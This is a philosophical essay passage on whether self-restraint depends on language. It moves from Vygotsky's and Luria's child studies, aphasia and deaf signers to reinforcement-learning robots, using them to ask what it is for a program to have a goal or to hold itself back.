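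Vygotsky thought that children's talk to themselves has a use, and he tested this by making their tasks harder. For example, a child who was drawing might find that the pencil he needed was missing. Children talked to themselves nearly twice as much when they met these difficulties, and one boy told himself that he could use a red pencil and wet it to make it look darker. This fits Vygotsky's view, but people also swear more when a job is going badly, and swearing doesn't necessarily help.

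Vygotsky's younger colleague Alexander Luria looked for more direct evidence. He first compared how well words and sights guide children under two. When the experimenter asked for one of two objects, some children would sometimes hand over one and sometimes the other, because whatever caught their eye influenced them more than the request.

Luria's best-known experiments, presented in *The Role of Speech in the Regulation of Normal and Abnormal Behavior* (1961), used a rubber bulb that recorded each squeeze. A two-year-old would squeeze the bulb when told to, but might squeeze harder when told to stop. Children of three or four had trouble squeezing just once for each flash of a light, but did better if they said "Go!" at each flash. Two-year-olds got worse when they tried to speak and squeeze together.

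Luria then asked children to squeeze for one colour of light and not for another. When three-year-olds said "Don't squeeze" at the second colour, they tended to squeeze as they spoke. Luria concluded that at this age speaking sets off the movement, whatever the words mean. Saying "Don't squeeze" did not stop children from squeezing until they were about five, and soon afterwards they no longer needed to say it aloud.

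A dog that has learned to leave food alone when its owner says "leave it" would probably learn to do the same for a whistle. If Luria was right, a three-year-old's own words affect him in a similar way, and they help him restrain himself for a reason only later, when he responds to their meaning.

On this account, having words isn't enough. *Speech and practical intellectual activity of a child* reports that children overcame their impulsiveness in practical tasks by using speech, but that merely replacing a movement with a word didn't change how they thought. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria recalls studying children with intellectual disabilities, whose speech had not taken on this role.

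Other psychologists had trouble replicating Luria's results. In *A Test of Luria's Hypotheses Concerning the Development of Verbal Self-Regulation*, Miller, Shelton and Flavell (1970) found that children squeezed more accurately as they got older, but that speaking aloud didn't help them. In his dissertation, David Bloor found that speaking sometimes disrupted moving and moving sometimes disrupted speaking, depending on how naturally the response went with the signal. He suggested that the two compete for a limited capacity and otherwise have little to do with each other.

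Luria's defenders replied that the people who failed to reproduce his results had misunderstood what he was studying and used the wrong methods. That may be true of some of them. But if an effect is hard to find outside the laboratory that first reported it, we shouldn't rely on its details, including the ages Luria gave for each stage.

Speech may also help simply because it takes time. Diamond, Kirkham and Amso (2002), in *Conditions Under Which Young Children Can Hold Two Rules in Mind and Inhibit a Prepotent Response*, used the sun and moon pictures again. This time, before the child could answer, the experimenter sang a short tune with the instruction to think about the answer. Four-year-olds did much better, and the researchers thought the tune helped mainly by making them wait. In the race between pressing and stopping, too, delaying the press makes stopping more likely to win. A child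 who says "Go!" before she squeezes may benefit in the same way.

There is better evidence that the meaning of words can help children wait. In *Cognitive Appraisals and Transformations in Delay Behavior* (1975), Mischel and Baker suggested that some children think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds and that others think about how marshmallows taste. The children who thought about clouds waited longer. Both groups had listened to an adult's suggestion and had something to think about, so the difference must come from what they thought about. Numerals may have helped Boysen and Berntson's chimpanzees in a similar way, but a child can think of a cloud while still looking at the marshmallow itself.

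### Keeping the inner voice busy

Adults seldom tell themselves aloud to stop, though many do it silently. Giving them something else to say can interfere with this. Tullett and Inzlicht (2010), in *The voice of self-control*, had people do a go/no-go task. Some did a verbal task at the same time, which occupied their inner voice. Others did a spatial task, which was also distracting but left them free to talk to themselves. In one version, people also had to switch between rules.

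The people doing the verbal task pressed more readily and impulsively. Both groups had two tasks to do, so distraction alone is unlikely to explain this. But a person who presses more readily will also respond to more of the signals that call for a press. She may still tell the signals apart as well as ever and just be less cautious.

It is also unclear how the inner voice helped the people who could use it. They may have been telling themselves not to press, or just reminding themselves of the rule. Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The Role of Inner Speech in Task Switching*, found some support for reminding. People worked through lists of sums, alternating between two kinds. Repeating words aloud made it harder to switch, but much less so when a mark beside each sum, such as a plus sign, showed them what to do. The inner voice was therefore probably reminding them what to do when there was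 no mark.

A phrase would still be useful to Paul because it is easy to remember. If he has resolved on the way to lunch not to let Neil provoke him, he has to remember that when Neil starts talking. But someone else might manage with a picture of his niece's face.

People also differ in how much they talk to themselves. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared people who reported a lot of inner speech with people who reported very little. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and judging whether words rhymed, but they switched between tasks just as well. Perhaps they used other methods, such as counting on their fingers or muttering. If so, inner speech is one method among several, and interrupting it mostly harms people who rely on it.

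None of these people had lost their language. A woman repeating a word over and over still knows English, remembers what the experimenter told her, and could stop at any moment. The experiments therefore test whether people need to talk to themselves while they hold back, not whether they could have learned to hold back without ever learning to speak.

### Adults who have lost their language

A stroke or an infection on the left side of the brain can leave someone with aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand language. In severe cases the person may say only a few isolated words and be unable to tell "the lion killed the man" from "the man killed the lion".

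Varley and Siegal (2000), in *Evidence for Cognition without Grammar from Causal Reasoning and 'Theory of Mind' in an Agrammatic Aphasic Patient*, tested a man with agrammatic aphasia. He couldn't form sentences and did badly at understanding them, but he could work out what had caused an event. He could also work out what someone else would wrongly expect to find in a container, so he could distinguish what a person believed from what was true. Davidson thought this distinction depended on language. In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Varley and three colleagues reported that three men with severe aphasia could do arithmetic, including sums with brackets, where the order of the steps matters much as word order does in a sentence.

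Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) reviewed such cases alongside brain scans in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought*. The brain areas that respond strongly when people hear or read sentences respond little when they do sums, solve puzzles or hold things in mind. Different areas become active when a task is demanding. The researchers conclude that language mainly lets people share thoughts they could have had without it.

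The evidence about restraint itself is more mixed. Many people with aphasia do poorly on tests of control. Baldo and colleagues (2005), in *Is Problem Solving Dependent on Language?*, gave stroke patients a test that required sorting cards by colour, shape or number and noticing when the rule changed. Patients with worse language scored lower. Healthy people also scored lower when they had to keep repeating a sound as they sorted.

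This seems to support Vygotsky, but a stroke that damages language often also damages nearby brain areas that matter for control. Even if losing language does make sorting harder, that doesn't show that restraint requires language. A single person with almost no language who clearly restrained himself would show that he didn't need language at that moment.

*Linguistic and Other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia* (Lecours and Joanette, 1980) describes a monk, called Brother John, whose epilepsy caused spells in which he lost the use of language for hours, including his inner speech. One spell began on a train journey to a Swiss town he didn't know. He got off at the right station with his luggage and looked for a hotel. The first turned him away, so he found another and showed the receptionist his papers. In the restaurant he pointed to a line on the menu that he couldn't read.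 He disliked the dish that came, but he ate it. Then he went to bed, and when he woke up and could speak, he went down to explain himself.

Brother John kept pursuing an aim he had formed before the spell, and when one approach failed, he tried another. Afterwards he could also describe what he had been doing, which a dog or a person with permanent aphasia cannot do. He may have put some of it into words only then, but the hotel staff could see at the time that he hadn't wandered in by accident.

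Suppose Paul has a stroke and loses nearly all his language. At the next lunch, Neil sneers at him. Paul clenches his fist, looks across at his niece, and lowers his hand. He still seems to be restraining himself deliberately, even though he can't form the sentence "she is watching". Varley's work makes this easier to believe, because the people she tested could still understand what others thought and reason about cause and effect.

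Someone who thinks that restraint requires language could accept all of this. Paul had forty years of talking in which to learn what a reason is, and a stroke need not take that knowledge away. Some people with severe aphasia also understand single words, so they may have lost grammar but kept many of the ideas that words gave them. Their cases are evidence that people don't need language at the time they hold back, but leave open whether they could have learned to hold back without it.

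### Growing up with too little language

Deaf children help with this question because they first get a language at different ages. A small minority have deaf parents who sign to them from birth, and these children learn a sign language about as early as hearing children learn to speak. Most have hearing parents who don't sign when the child is born. These children may get only fragments of speech through hearing aids or a cochlear implant, and some don't encounter a sign language until they start school.

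In *Executive Function in Deaf Children*, Hall, Eigsti and colleagues (2018) tested whether deafness itself makes self-control harder. They compared 45 hearing children, 45 deaf children who had signed from birth, and 26 deaf children who used cochlear implants and hadn't had full access to language before they got them. If deafness were the cause, both deaf groups should have had difficulty. According to their parents, the children who had signed from birth had about as much control over their behaviour as hearing children, while the children with implants had more problems. The children's own test scores differed in the same direction, but the differences were too small to be reliable.

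Earlier, Harris (1978), in *The Relationship of Impulse Control to Parent Hearing Status, Manual Communication, and Academic Achievement in Deaf Children*, also found better impulse control in deaf children whose parents were deaf. Botting and colleagues (2017), in *Nonverbal Executive Function Is Mediated by Language*, tested more than two hundred deaf and hearing children. The deaf children did worse on nonverbal tests of control, and differences in vocabulary accounted for much of the gap. Differences in control didn't account for the gap in vocabulary, which suggests that language helps with control, rather than the reverse.

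But when children learn a language late, their parents can't easily explain why they must wait, warn them about what is coming or ask why they are upset. The children may also follow less at school and have fewer friends. A hearing child who grew up among people who couldn't talk to her might also find it hard to wait her turn. Deaf parents also know from experience how to get a deaf child's attention. The studies support the view that early language helps, but they don't show that it helps by letting children talk to themselves.

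These studies also don't show that control requires language. The children who learned language late had less control on average, but they had some, and nearly all of them knew some language by the time researchers tested them.

A few deaf adults have never learned any language. Susan Schaller, a sign language interpreter, described one of them in *A Man Without Words* (1991). She calls him Ildefonso, and he was twenty-seven when she met him in a class in Los Angeles. He could mime, but he didn't know that things had names. Yet he had supported himself by working and had learned to keep away from immigration officers, whom he recognised by their green uniforms.

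Her book is one person's account of one man, and nobody tested his self-control before she began to teach him. He had also lived among people who gestured to him, so he had some communication. But he probably couldn't have kept a job if he had grabbed whatever he wanted or hit everyone who annoyed him. Training might explain some of this restraint, as it might a dog's, but it is less plausible that someone had trained him for every occasion when he waited for his pay or walked past food he couldn't afford.

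If Ildefonso had sat in Paul's place, he could have seen that Neil was sneering, that Neil looked exhausted, and that a child was watching. He might have lowered his fist because of her. But he would have had great difficulty finding out that Neil had nursed their mother for two years unless he had seen it himself, whereas somebody could have told Paul in a sentence.

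## A learning program that has no language

Ildefonso had no words, but he had lived among people all his life. Some computer programs learn to collect points in a game without words, gestures or company. They are useful here because we can look up the numbers that produce their behavior, whereas we had to guess whether the terrier stood still because it expected the newspaper or because it no longer wanted to snap. If we know those numbers and still disagree about whether a program has a goal or is holding back, we disagree about what those words mean.

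### Learning from points

In reinforcement learning, a program observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a number called a reward, and observes the new state, which depends partly on what it did. Nobody tells it which action was correct. It has to find, by trial and error, a policy (a way of choosing an action in each state) that earns as much total reward as possible. This is harder than finding the action that brings the largest immediate reward, because an action that brings no reward now may lead to a state where the program can earn a lot later.

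Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains one common method, called Q-learning. The program stores an estimate, Q, of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each state. After acting, it moves the estimate for that action some way in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the old estimate, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. The discount γ makes later rewards count a little less. Like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this formula measures the difference between what the learner received and what it expected, but it counts the new state's estimated future reward as part of what the learner received.

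Suppose a game has a fork. Going left earns 1 point and ends the game, while going right earns nothing but leads to a chest worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each difference. The first time the program goes right, its estimate for going right stays at zero, but opening the chest raises the estimate for the chest to 5. The next time it goes right, the difference is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for going right rises to 2.25, which is more than the 1 point it can earn by going left.

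### What gives a program a goal

Butlin starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A bird that learns to eat red pellets has a state in its visual system that correlates with red pellets, and learning connects this state to pecking. Dretske thought this was enough for the pecking to be an action governed by thought.

Butlin thinks it can't be enough, because then AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, would be an agent. In training, AlexNet guesses a label and then receives the correct one, so it comes to respond selectively to pandas much as the bird does to pellets. But its guess has no effect on which picture comes next, and it pursues nothing. By contrast, the program at the fork goes right because of what going right makes possible. For Butlin, a system is an agent only if it produces some of its outputs through a learning process that is sensitive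 to how outputs affect later inputs and tends to increase reward over a whole series of inputs and outputs. He holds that all such systems, and nothing else, have goals.

He bases this on history, as many philosophers do with biological function. A heart's function is to pump because pumping caused hearts to persist, but a heart has no goal. A system has a goal when we can explain what the whole system does by how such actions have contributed to reward over many steps.

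This emphasis on history has odd results. Suppose an engineer records every move the program makes at the fork and trains a second program on the records, giving it the correct move each time. The copy also goes right, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training was sensitive only to whether its moves matched. He also accepts that an exact replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Yet if a replica of Paul clenched his fist, looked at the girl and lowered his hand, most of us would say that he had held back. Butlin replies that if we looked only at what happens in the moment, we couldn't distinguish AlexNet from a game-playing program, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. That is a good reason to consider history when a program acts on stored values, but a weaker one when a program calculates what its actions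 will lead to, because we could then point to the calculation as a difference in the moment.

Researchers' vocabulary may also have made these programs seem more like agents than they are. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that researchers were already using the word in 1995, before modern neural networks, so the name is no evidence about what training produces. Butlin's argument doesn't rest on the name, though. In a 2024 article listed on PhilPeople, he assumes that agency comes in several forms. He also warns that a goal in his sense isn't what psychologists test for when they distinguish goal-directed action from habit, so a program can have such a goal and pursue it entirely by habit.

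### Three robots and a loading bay

Suppose a warehouse robot can get to the packing desk by crossing a loading bay or by going round it. Crossing earns 1 point for saving time. But half the time a forklift is in the way, which costs the robot 3 points. On average, crossing is worth

1 − (½ × 3) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5

Going round is worth 0. Three robots with different programs all go round. Then the warehouse moves its forklifts elsewhere. This removes the penalty, so crossing is now worth 1.

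The storing robot keeps only the two values, −0.5 and 0. It keeps taking the long route, and it could do so forever because nothing on that route changes the bay's value. For this reason, programmers often make such programs choose at random now and then. If the robot corrects a fifth of the difference each time it crosses the bay, the bay's value rises from −0.5 to −0.2 and then to 0.04, so the robot has to cross twice by chance before the value exceeds 0 and it starts choosing to cross. If it makes a random crossing once every twenty trips, that will take about forty trips.

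The planning robot keeps a model of what each route leads to, including the chance of meeting a forklift, and calculates the value of each route before it sets off. When an update to its model changes that chance from a half to zero, it calculates the value of crossing as 1 − (0 × 3) = 1 and crosses on its next trip. With an out-of-date model, it would have gone round like the storing robot.

The rule-keeping robot has the same up-to-date model and also gets 1. But it has a revisable standing rule against crossing the bay, and it goes round.

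| Robot | Its figure for crossing after the forklifts leave | What it does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storing | −0.5 | Goes round until it happens to try the bay |
| Planning | 1 | Crosses |
| Rule-keeping | 1 | Goes round until it revises the rule |

If this were the only choice the robots learned about, Butlin wouldn't count any of them as agents. Their task would be like choosing between slot machines, where one pull doesn't affect what the player can do next. In this example, then, the bay is one stage of a longer delivery round. The storing robot now has a goal in Butlin's sense, and so does the planning robot if it learned its model. If a programmer supplied the whole model, Butlin would say the planning robot had no goal, because it would have learned nothing.

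Others would draw the line between storing and planning. According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the results of its different possible actions, which would exclude the storing robot. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that perhaps the clearest mark of goal-directed behaviour is that a goal combines with new knowledge to change what a creature does. The planning robot also does much better than the storing robot by that standard.

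*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that robots of the storing kind can have intentions. It uses the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants it, believes his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Reward can stand in for wanting, and a policy shaped by experience can perhaps stand in for the belief. The paper admits that this may stretch "belief" too far, and concludes that such a program has intentions only when we consider it together with the environment where it learned.

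That condition matters once the forklifts have gone. The storing robot is still avoiding a penalty it would no longer receive. We can't inform it of the change, because it could only record the information in its figure for crossing, and overwriting that figure would be more like retraining the robot than telling it something.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more general doubt, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Tests of behaviour depend on what the tester already assumes a goal to be, and tests of a system's internal states depend on how one interprets them. But some facts about the three robots don't depend on the observer. Only the planning robot and the rule-keeping robot would notice the change without crossing the bay, whatever we call this ability. The objection does apply when we ask which parts belong to the robot.

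### Is anything held back?

The planning robot passes the test proposed earlier for rats, since it crossed as soon as its reason for going round was gone. So while there were forklifts, it went round because of the penalty its model predicted. This doesn't show that it was restraining itself, because its figure for crossing was −0.5 and nothing in it was tending toward the bay. The 1 point and the penalty were just two terms in a sum, though one could call the first a pull and the second a check on it.

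The storing robot has even less to hold back, because its program no longer separates what crossing gains from what it costs.

The rule-keeping robot, by contrast, calculates in favour of crossing and would cross if the rule didn't stop it, so this is at least inhibition. But the rule may be like a muzzle, and a muzzled dog isn't restraining itself. Engineers sometimes put a "shield" between a learning program and its surroundings to block certain actions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* notes that we could choose to regard the shield as a second system within the agent. That wouldn't make the blocking self-control, just as counting the muzzle as part of the dog wouldn't mean that the dog was restraining itself.

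The robot's ability to revise the rule might make the rule its own, but this depends on when it does so. If it dropped the rule whenever the day's figure favored crossing, the rule would never stop it. If it dropped the rule at random, it would have no reason for keeping it on the other days. It needs grounds for the rule that don't depend on the day's figure alone.

Suppose the robot only has time to look two steps ahead during the day. At night it looks twenty steps ahead and finds that crossing the bay usually leaves it stuck behind other robots later. So it adopts a rule against crossing, which it reviews every night. When the two-step calculation gives 1 the next morning, the robot keeps the rule, because that calculation is the one that goes wrong. This resembles the resolution Paul might make on the way to lunch.

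An engineer could replace this rule with a 2-point penalty for crossing. The figure would then be 1 − 2 = −1, and there would be nothing to hold back. But not every rule can be replaced by a penalty. Abel and Ho describe a proof that, in any finite environment of the usual kind, there is some way of dividing policies into good and bad that no reward based only on the latest state can capture.

For example, a robot might have to go down two corridors, one after the other, keeping to the same side in both. An engineer assigns a number of points to each side of each corridor, four numbers in all. The total for left-left plus the total for right-right includes each number once, and so does the total for left-right plus the total for right-left. The two sums are equal, so the two permitted routes can't both score higher than both forbidden ones. The engineer could solve this by making the reward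 in the second corridor depend on which side the robot took in the first.

Rules can also keep a robot from undoing its own work. A planning robot whose estimates change slightly every minute may start round the bay, turn back to cross it, and then change course again. Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that the better a system is at calculating how to reach its goals, the more it needs something to keep those goals from undermining one another. On his view, having such mechanisms is a separate way in which one system can be more of an agent than another.

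Bratman thought that people need intentions partly for this reason, since an intention settles what to do and leaves only how to do it. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) disputes this, treating planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions in a model. On this view, a person selects ends and means together, with no separate stage at which an intention settles what to do. This describes the planning robot well. But people who simulate outcomes may also settle on one of them, and the rule-keeping robot shows how a program could do both, since it keeps its rule through the day while making and discarding calculations.

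So the rule-keeping robot comes closest to restraint, if it keeps the rule for a reason of this kind. For the restraint to be deliberate, the robot would also have to be aware of being inclined to cross. The number 1 in its memory is weak evidence of that awareness, since a thermometer also contains a reading. The evidence would be better if the robot used the fact that its morning calculations tend to favour the bay, for example by planning its round at night to avoid the bay at its busiest time. Even that would show only that the robot kept track of its own tendencies, which may be less than being aware of them.

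### Whether anything has to matter to the robot

Some people will object that the robot doesn't care whether it gets to the packing desk. *Desire homuncularism* develops this thought from the late work of Daniel Dennett and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. It proposes that a system really cares about something only if its desires are built out of simpler desires in its parts. A company still pursues profit when it replaces an employee, but a volunteer club's aims shift when it gains or loses members, because those aims come from what the members want. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is like the company. Its goal is easier to fake, much as someone could satisfy a wish for profit by altering a spreadsheet.

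In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also look for the basis of agency in the physical processes from which life began, rather than in maximising reward. The warehouse robots have a fixed reward function only because an engineer wrote one. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) observes that living creatures typically have none, because what counts as rewarding depends on the goals they are pursuing at the time.

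The arithmetic supports part of this. If we multiplied every number in the example by ten, the robots would make the same choices. If we added 5 to the value of each route, crossing would be worth 4.5 and going round 5, so they would still go round, although neither value would be negative. So the minus sign on the penalty doesn't make it bad for the robot. For the terrier, though, there is presumably a real difference between being hit with a newspaper and getting a slightly smaller biscuit.

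But this shows only that reward isn't the same as mattering, not that a goal requires mattering. We can explain why the planning robot crossed the bay, and predict what it will do if someone blocks the other route, by citing the desk it is heading for and what its model contains. If we refused to call the desk its goal, we would need another word for the same thing. It is also possible to be driven toward something without benefiting from getting it. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many philosophers who think welfare consists in satisfied desires exclude certain compulsions for this reason. A man who has to count the stairs every time he climbs them has an aim, though reaching the right total may do him no good. But he does suffer if he is interrupted, and we have no evidence that the robot would.

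It is also doubtful that only living things could have something at stake. *Desire homuncularism* allows that a machine might have the right organisation. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin argues against the view that only self-maintaining systems could have experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin's reasons are that animals have such experiences about events outside themselves, such as reproduction, and that a machine could replicate the internal processes involved.

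Butlin's conditions for such experiences again distinguish the robots. The state must evaluate something that is happening or that the system imagines, and must motivate a suitable response. He adds, more tentatively, that it should feed into further thinking rather than cause the action directly. He thinks the action values in a program like the storing robot's are more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the evaluation. The rule-keeping robot does use its figure for an imagined crossing in a further step, when it checks the figure against the rule. But Butlin's last condition is that the state be conscious, and we can't tell from the robot's arithmetic whether it is.
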